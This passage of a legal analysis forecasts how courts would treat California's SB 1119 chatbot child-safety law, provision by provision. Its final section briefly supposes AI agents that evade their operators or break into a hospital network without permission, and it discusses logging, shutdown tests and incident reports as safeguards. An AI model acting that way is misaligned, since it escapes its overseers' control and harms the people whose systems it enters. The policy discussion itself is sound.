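The other limit is the *dormant Commerce Clause*. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law against sending minors harmful material online under this rule. The judge reasoned that the law would in effect regulate websites and conversations in other states.

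That reasoning has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from elsewhere. The Supreme Court let the law stand and rejected a general rule against state laws that change how people do business in other states. SB 1119 similarly applies to chatbots that companies offer in California, and it treats Californian companies and others alike.

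The executive order nevertheless names interstate commerce as a ground on which the task force can sue. The task force's best target would be a child-safety law that forced a developer to retrain the model it sells nationwide, because most of the cost would fall outside the state. Such a law would also come closest to general AI regulation. But when a California law made Iowa pig farmers rebuild barns to keep selling in the state, the Court did not think that burden was enough to defeat the law. A developer would need to show a much heavier burden, or that the law did little for children.

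## What a court would do with a chatbot law, provision by provision

No company appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot law in court as of early December 2026. The closest case is xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. The judge refused to block the ban and did not decide whether AI output is speech. Masnick had called the ban "ridiculously overbroad" on Techdirt. After the ruling, Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized the judge for letting a delay of almost three months decide whether the loss of speech rights was irreparable. In June 2025, a Tennessee judge similarly refused to block that state's parental-consent law because NetChoice had not shown irreparable injury. A chatbot company could likewise lose its first motion without the judge deciding the First Amendment question.

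Forecasts about California's SB 1119 are therefore inferences from rulings on other laws. Most also depend on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question *Garcia* left open. The forecasts below assume that it is protected, because otherwise California could easily justify most of the law.

### NetChoice's record so far

NetChoice (2025) reported ten new cases and four permanent injunctions that year, but these totals cover all its issue areas, not just child safety. The narrower count below starts from the laws. It relies on the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026), both from August, and adds later suits and rulings.

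The table counts state laws meant to protect minors online that NetChoice, alone or with another trade group, has challenged in federal court since December 2022. Suits that companies filed for themselves do not count. Each law appears once, under its main duty. A law is "blocked" if an order stops the state from enforcing any part of it. The stages are current as of early December 2026 for Florida, Georgia, Ohio and the suits filed since October, and as of late August for the rest.

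| Main duty | Laws | Blocked in whole or part | Not blocked | No ruling on an injunction | Appeals decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks or parental consent for accounts | 8 | 4 (Arkansas Act 689, Louisiana, Nebraska, Ohio) | 4 (Florida, Georgia, Mississippi, Tennessee) | 0 | Ohio, Florida and Georgia, all for the state |
| Limits on features or time | 5 | 4 (Arkansas Act 900, California SB 976, Utah, Virginia) | 0 | 1 (New York's SAFE for Kids Act) | California, split |
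| Design codes and duties of care | 4 | 1 (California's Design Code) | 0 | 3 (Maryland, South Carolina, Vermont) | California, split |
| Protection from harmful content | 2 | 2 (Arkansas Act 901, Texas HB 18) | 0 | 0 | Texas, for NetChoice |
| Warning labels | 4 | 1 (Colorado) | 0 | 3 (California AB 56, Minnesota, New York S4505) | None |
| Total | 23 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

NetChoice has blocked at least part of 12 of the 16 laws on which a court has ruled. That count overstates its success because it includes Ohio, where NetChoice lost the appeal and keeps its injunction only while it seeks Supreme Court review. Only the cases over Ohio's law, Arkansas's Act 689 and Louisiana's law (Biometric Update, *NetChoice wins permanent injunction to Louisiana social media age check law*) have produced a final judgment in the trial court, and the other orders are preliminary. NetChoice also chooses which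 laws to challenge, and Mayer Brown lists some that nobody has challenged, so the count is weak evidence about the average child-safety law.

States have won when they regulated who may open an account. They have lost both cases over laws meant to shield children from harmful content, and those two laws most resemble SB 1119's list of forbidden chatbot behavior.

### The form of the suit

Outside free-speech cases, someone challenging a law on its face usually has to show that it is invalid in every application. *Moody* confirmed an easier test for speech cases, under which the challenger wins if a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". The Court warned that a facial challenge still comes "at a cost", because the challenger has to establish whom the law covers and what it requires of each of them, then show which applications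 violate the First Amendment and how they weigh against the rest.

A challenger to SB 1119 would have to describe companion apps, general assistants, and perhaps a language tutor or religious adviser that remembers its users. The challenger would also have to address each duty separately, since a two-hour limit would affect a role-playing app differently than it would a homework assistant.

Lower courts have applied the test unevenly. Judge Batchelder in *Yost* and the Ninth Circuit in its 2026 ruling on the Design Code rejected facial claims because NetChoice's record contained too little evidence. In the Florida half of *Moody*, now back in the trial court, the judge found in June 2026 that important facts remained in dispute and set a trial for February 2027, almost six years after the suit began. Facial challenges still succeed against provisions that require the same thing of every company,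 such as the Design Code's risk assessments and Colorado's health notices.

An Arkansas ruling on Act 901's ban on addictive designs falls between these. Judge Brooks considered the features one at a time. He thought the state could probably forbid infinite scroll, because a "load more" button gives users the same speech. But he thought banning likes and comments because they addict some people would burden everyone else. He blocked the ban even though some of its applications were probably valid. The Louisiana court avoided much of this sorting by deciding its case as applied.

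The most promising suit against SB 1119 would probably come from a single developer. The developer could challenge the risk assessment and the flattery rule on their face, because they apply to every company in the same way, and challenge the time and memory limits only as applied to its own product. A trade group would have more trouble with the as-applied challenge. In the SB 976 case, the Ninth Circuit said that each member's algorithm had to be examined separately, and a judge could say the same of chatbots.

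### Proof that chatbots harm children

SB 1119 lists the harms it is meant to prevent but cites no evidence that chatbots cause them. The only legislative findings in the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, explain why audit reports must be confidential. California can still offer evidence in court, but most of it would have to come from outside the statute.

It could start with surveys. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly. About a third had discussed a serious matter with a chatbot instead of a person. These numbers show that any problem affects many children, but not that companions harm them, and most of the teenagers who used companions still spent more time with their friends than with the companions.

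Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, but the main ones tested adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

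The evidence on flattery is better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) relied on a Stanford study, published in *Science*, in which eleven models endorsed bad behavior far more often than people did. In the study's experiments, which had more than 2,400 participants, a single exchange with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, and more certain that they were right. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and wanted to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the flattery in.

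*Brown* required a direct causal link between the speech and harm to minors. Unlike California's video-game studies, the Stanford experiments establish causation, but they measured adults' attitudes after a brief exchange. Even if teenagers responded the same way, refusing to apologize to a friend is not the "severe" psychological harm that SB 1119 describes. The suicides are severe harm, but the evidence about their cause consists mainly of chat logs and allegations that no jury has yet tested. No study yet shows that ordinary use of a chatbot causes serious harm to teenagers.

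Judges differ on how much mixed evidence matters. Clay accepted a mixed record in *Yost*, and Masnick accused the court of relying on "cherry-picked" horror stories while ignoring research that complicated them. NetChoice (2026) opened its complaint against Nebraska with a list of earlier scares over books, movies, television, rock music and video games. A judge applying strict scrutiny under *Brown* would probably take that comparison seriously. Under intermediate scrutiny, the same evidence could be enough to uphold a duty, because the legislature may act on a reasonable prediction. California's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether each duty is content-based.

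### Age checks and default settings

A challenger could argue that the definition of a companion chatbot makes the whole law content-based. Most of the definition describes what the system can do, such as sustain a relationship. The exemption for video game characters is less neutral, because it covers only characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. Several trial courts have applied strict scrutiny to social media laws because they exempted news or sports sites. California would cite *City of Austin v. Reagan* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed a city to distinguish between signs by location even though an official had to read a sign to apply the rule. That argument is only partly convincing, because the game exemption depends on which topics a character can discuss. A court could solve the problem by removing the exemption, but that would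 extend the law to more speech. More likely, a court would treat the definition as neutral, as the Ninth Circuit did with SB 976, and judge each duty separately.

On that assumption, the age-assurance rule would face intermediate scrutiny and probably survive. The closest precedent is the Design Code's age-estimation rule, which the Ninth Circuit allowed California to enforce in 2026. California can argue that most adults will only have entered a birth date on a phone. A company's better argument is that people without an age signal from a phone might have to establish their age before asking about an illness or a failing marriage. In the Act 689 case, the Arkansas court found that age checks deter adults from speaking. But SB 1119's fallback method comes from a rule in SB 976 that the Ninth Circuit has said it is too early to judge, so a court might postpone this part of the dispute.

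Two rulings on time limits conflict. Judge Davila refused to block SB 976's one-hour default for feeds, while Judge Giles blocked Virginia's limit and thought it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. California would argue that SB 1119's limit applies regardless of subject, leaves every other source of information open and lets parents change it. A company would point out that a teenager cannot change the setting if no parent has linked an account. A 17-year-old with absent or uncooperative parents would therefore be limited to two hours a day, including for schoolwork. When the Eleventh Circuit first let Florida enforce HB 3, it emphasized that the law did not apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, whereas SB 1119 does. The limit is more likely than not to survive for younger children, but its chances for older ones are close to even.

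A court's ruling on the memory default depends largely on whether the judge sees it as a rule about collecting data or about using it. A Texas trial court found that a ban on collecting minors' personal information placed no burden on speech, and the Seventh Circuit has said much the same about driving records. But SB 1119 restricts how the chatbot uses earlier conversations. *Sorrell* treats such limits on use as a speech question, and a Louisiana court relied on similar concerns when it blocked a ban on using minors' data to choose the ads they see. That court doubted that targeted ads in particular hurt children and suggested letting children opt out.

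California could defend a plain memory switch as a privacy rule that applies regardless of what the child talked about. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may turn memory on by default if it adds effective safeguards, such as keeping the chatbot from returning to topics the company considers risky. Sorting conversations by topic makes a neutral rule look content-based. The plain switch would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, but a court might block the topic-based safeguard.

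Of the default settings, the ban on notifications is the least likely to survive in court. SB 1119 turns notifications off all day. SB 976 stopped them only at night and during school, and Davila still blocked that restriction. In the federal injury suits against social media companies, the judge also dismissed claims about the timing and clustering of the platforms' own notifications, because changing these would change when and how much the companies speak. California answers that a parent can turn notifications back on and the child can open the app at any time, but a similar parental override did not save the restriction in SB 976.

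### Forbidden replies and flattery

Texas's HB 18 required platforms to have a strategy for keeping minors away from content that promotes self-harm, substance abuse and bullying. The trial judge called this "as content based as it gets". In July 2026, the Fifth Circuit kept the provision blocked, but because Section 230 overrides it. A chatbot developer probably could not rely on Section 230, since its own model generates the replies, so a court would have to decide the First Amendment question.

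Arkansas's Act 901 is an even closer match because it made platforms liable for knowingly exposing a minor to content that advocated suicide if the minor then attempted it. Brooks applied strict scrutiny and asked why the state's existing criminal law against encouraging suicide was not enough. California has a better answer than Arkansas did. Its criminal law punishes a person who deliberately encourages a suicide, but when a chatbot encourages one, there may be no such person. A company would reply that families can already sue for negligence, and that a broad rule would make it censor conversations that help most users in order to protect a few unusually vulnerable ones. Brooks made the second argument against Act 901's separate ban on harmful designs.

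A court would not treat all fourteen listed behaviors the same way. *Ginsberg* protects the ban on sexual material that is obscene for minors. The rule against encouraging a child to self-harm could pass strict scrutiny if a judge read "encouraging" to mean urging that particular child to act. It helps that SB 1119 requires only reasonable measures and lets chatbots give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But the self-harm clause also covers encouraging a child to drink alcohol, and a court would worry that this might restrict stories with drunken characters.

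The rules on emotional attachment are more vulnerable, as is the ban on claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. California can forbid a chatbot from falsely claiming to be human because that is deception. But philosophers dispute whether a machine could be conscious, and the law lets a chatbot deny that it is conscious but not assert it. A company would argue that this is viewpoint discrimination under *Chiles*. California would respond that it is regulating a sales technique, not a debate. A court might accept that if the chatbot used the claim to keep a child talking, but the rule as written also covers a philosophy lesson. The bans on consciousness claims and emotional reliance would probably fail, while the ban on romance is more likely to survive because of its connection to sexual exploitation.

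The flattery rule would probably fail. A court would apply strict scrutiny, for which the nearest precedent is SB 976's rule on like counts. The rule is also open to a vagueness challenge, because the law does not define "disproportionate to the context" and two teachers could reasonably disagree about whether praise fits that description. The nearest precedent on vagueness is the Design Code's ban on uses "materially detrimental" to children. California's experimental evidence is strongest for this rule, and the state can argue that companies already measure flattery in testing. It could save more of the rule by basing it on a published test, so that a company would know in advance whether it had passed.

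Earlier versions of SB 1119 would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, according to the successive digests that CalMatters reproduces. California avoided a larger vagueness problem by dropping that requirement late in the process. South Carolina enacted a comparable duty of reasonable care in 2026, covering "severe emotional distress" and "highly offensive" intrusions on privacy. NetChoice (2026) objected in its complaint that "characterizing speech as a tort does not change the First Amendment". SB 1119 as enacted lists similar harms, but uses them mainly to determine what a company must study and mitigate. A ruling against South Carolina would still threaten the mitigation duty, which requires reasonable measures against any risk of such harm that the company finds.

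### Notices, risk assessments and audits

The duty to tell users that a chatbot is an AI is the provision most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. *Zauderer* is the closest precedent, and the main doubt is whether the notice counts as commercial speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts disagree about what to examine when deciding this. The Colorado judge looked at the required message, the Fifth Circuit at the web pages carrying it, and the Eleventh Circuit at the exchange in which users trade their data for access to a service. The notice would likely qualify under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, and it would have a reasonable chance under the Fifth Circuit's if the company sells subscriptions. Even under intermediate scrutiny, preventing a child from mistaking software for a person is a strong reason to require a short statement.

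SB 1119 also requires companies to publish a child safety policy. In a case about New York's law on hateful conduct, the Second Circuit observed that a platform's policies may be controversial but "the fact that they are what they are is not". In June 2026, New York's highest court then read that law as not requiring platforms to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. SB 1119's requirement would be safest from a First Amendment challenge if California read it similarly and let companies describe their safeguards without endorsing the state's view of what harms children.

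Both sides would begin their arguments about the risk assessment with the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling against the Design Code. California could present SB 1119's assessment as a test report on the company's own product, since it must include results, methods and benchmarks. A company would answer that a chatbot harms a child psychologically through what it says, so the company must still decide which words would hurt "a reasonable child" and then suppress them.

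This duty is the hardest to predict. A court could divide it by type of harm, because a company doesn't have to take a position on ideas to evaluate whether its chatbot leaks private data or pushes children to spend money. The psychological part would probably face strict scrutiny and has a somewhat less than even chance of surviving. The financial and privacy parts would more likely face a milder test and pass.

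No court has ruled on a duty quite like the child-safety audit. The nearest rulings, such as *X Corp.*, concern reports to the state. An auditor under SB 1119 mostly checks whether a company has the required controls and follows them, as a financial auditor would. A company's strongest objection is to the public summary, which could force it to announce that it had failed a contested standard. It could also object to the cost. An Arkansas judge found a required dashboard for parents unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*, because platforms would have had to collect information on every visitor, but the audit requires no such collection. The audit would probably survive intermediate scrutiny as applied to whatever duties remained in force, though a judge might refuse to consider a challenge in 2027 because the first audits are not due until 2029.

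### What a partial victory would leave

Under SB 1119, if a court invalidates one provision or application, the rest should stand. California courts also ask whether the invalid part is grammatically and functionally separable, and whether the legislature would have enacted the rest without it. The fourteen behaviors are easy to separate because each has its own clause. Striking the risk assessment would do more damage, because the duty to mitigate applies to the risks that the assessment identifies. The audit would cover less if a court struck any of the duties it checks.

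Losing the age-assurance section would damage the law most, because most of the duties apply to an operator that allows children "once age has been determined" under that section. If a court struck it down, the court would have to decide whether those duties still applied to anyone. California could point to AB 1043, a separate law that already gives companies an age signal and treats them as knowing the age it indicates.

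Severance could also leave children with fewer protections than before. Deleting a duty isn't unconstitutional, so SB 1119's deletion of SB 243's special duties to minors could stand even if a court blocked the replacements. California would have to argue that the legislature would never have removed the old rules without the new ones, which is probably true.

A victory might also help only the company that sued. In the SB 976 case, NetChoice (2024) asked the court to stop enforcement against its own members. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to protect the plaintiffs. A small companion app that doesn't belong to NetChoice could therefore remain subject to rules that California can't enforce against Google, although it could cite the ruling if the state tried to enforce them against it.

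An injunction against the attorney general would not necessarily stop others from enforcing the law. SB 1119 also lets local prosecutors seek penalties and lets families sue over harm from missing safeguards. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to let abortion providers block private suits in advance by suing the state's judges and clerks. A developer could therefore win against the attorney general and still have to make the same First Amendment argument against a family in state court. Until an appeals court ruled, many companies would probably comply with the blocked provisions anyway.

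Holland & Knight (2026) expects courts to trim vague standards more often than they throw out whole regulations. SB 1119 fits that forecast. Courts would most likely keep its requirements for age checks, AI notices, audits and some parental defaults, but strike down many of its rules about a chatbot's personality.

### The same duties for adults

If California extended SB 1119 to everyone, it could no longer defend the law by its interest in protecting children, so it couldn't rely on *Ginsberg* or appeal to parental authority. Under *Butler*, a state can't limit adults to what is suitable for a child. The table compares the predictions.

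| Duty | For children | For adults |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Probably valid | No purpose, since everyone gets the same product |
| Time and memory defaults | Probably valid, except for older teenagers' time limits and topic-based safeguards | Valid only if users can change the settings themselves |
| Notifications off | Probably invalid | Probably invalid |
| No sexual material | Valid | Valid only for material obscene for adults, or involving real children |
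| No encouragement of self-harm | Valid if read narrowly | Valid for direct help or urging, doubtful beyond that |
| No claims of consciousness or encouragement of reliance | Probably invalid | Invalid, except for deception |
| No excessive flattery | Probably invalid | Invalid |
| AI notice | Valid | Valid |
| Risk assessment | Mixed | Mixed, with the best odds for privacy and fraud |
| Audit | Probably valid for the remaining duties | Probably valid for the remaining duties |

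The case for requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI is as strong for adults as for children, because the purpose is to prevent deception and adults can be deceived too. Privacy also matters at any age, so a state could require companies to let every user turn off memory. It could not plausibly stop a 40-year-old from talking to a chatbot for a third hour, but a reminder or an optional timer would leave that choice to the adult.

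The experiments on flattery tested adults, so California has better evidence of its effect on adults than on children. Flattery made people surer of themselves and less inclined to apologize, but a government has very little power to protect adults from speech that gives them a high opinion of themselves, and better evidence would not change that. A state might do more by requiring companies to publish how their models score on a flattery test, which would inform users without restricting the models' replies.

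Suicide differs from the other harmful outputs because the state's interest in preserving life doesn't depend on age. SB 243's crisis protocol already covers adults, and its referral to a crisis line is easy to defend. The accompanying duty to prevent "suicide" content is much broader and could cover an adult's conversation about *Hamlet* or assisted-dying law.

A court would judge a risk assessment or audit requirement by the duty it enforces. A state can ask an auditor to check a company's privacy controls for the benefit of all its customers, but it cannot use an audit to enforce a speech restriction that would be invalid on its own. Child-safety law can therefore supply a tested procedure for auditing AI, but a legislature that wants to extend the procedure to adults needs a justification other than protecting children for the rule being audited.

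### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Under either kind of scrutiny, a rule has to serve the interest the state claims, so evidence about lonely teenagers does not help a state justify rules against AI-assisted hacking. A law on cyberattacks needs its own evidence about computers, and a law on loss of control needs evidence about systems that evade their operators. Florida's motion against OpenAI illustrates the problem by relying on security incidents in a case about children.

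A separate law might nonetheless be easier to defend, because many measures against these dangers do not regulate what a model tells a reader. A state could require a developer to protect its model from theft, log what its agents do, keep a working way to shut them down and report break-ins. Forbidding an agent to enter a hospital's network without permission would regulate an act against a computer and restrict no one's access to ideas. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts protect computer code when it communicates ideas. The argument for extending that protection to code that an agent writes and runs against a server, with no human reader, is weak.

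A law burdens speech again when it controls explanations. A rule that stops a chatbot from telling a student how a famous computer worm spread restricts information, however serious the danger of hacking. The state would have to distinguish that lesson from working instructions for an attack. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) offers the government some support. The Supreme Court let Congress forbid even peaceful advice to designated terrorist groups, and deferred to the government's judgment about the danger. But that case involved coordinated help to known foreign groups and the federal government's authority over national security. A state regulating answers to the general public could not count on the same deference.

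Security and control duties also avoid the main evidentiary problem in *Brown*. If a rule regulates conduct, or burdens speech only incidentally, the legislature can act on a reasonable prediction of harm without first proving a direct causal link. It would still need to show that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it. For unauthorized access to computers, it could cite incidents that have already happened. Larger-scale loss of control is more speculative, so a court would probably be more willing to uphold requirements for logs, shutdown tests and incident reports than a ban on training a model.
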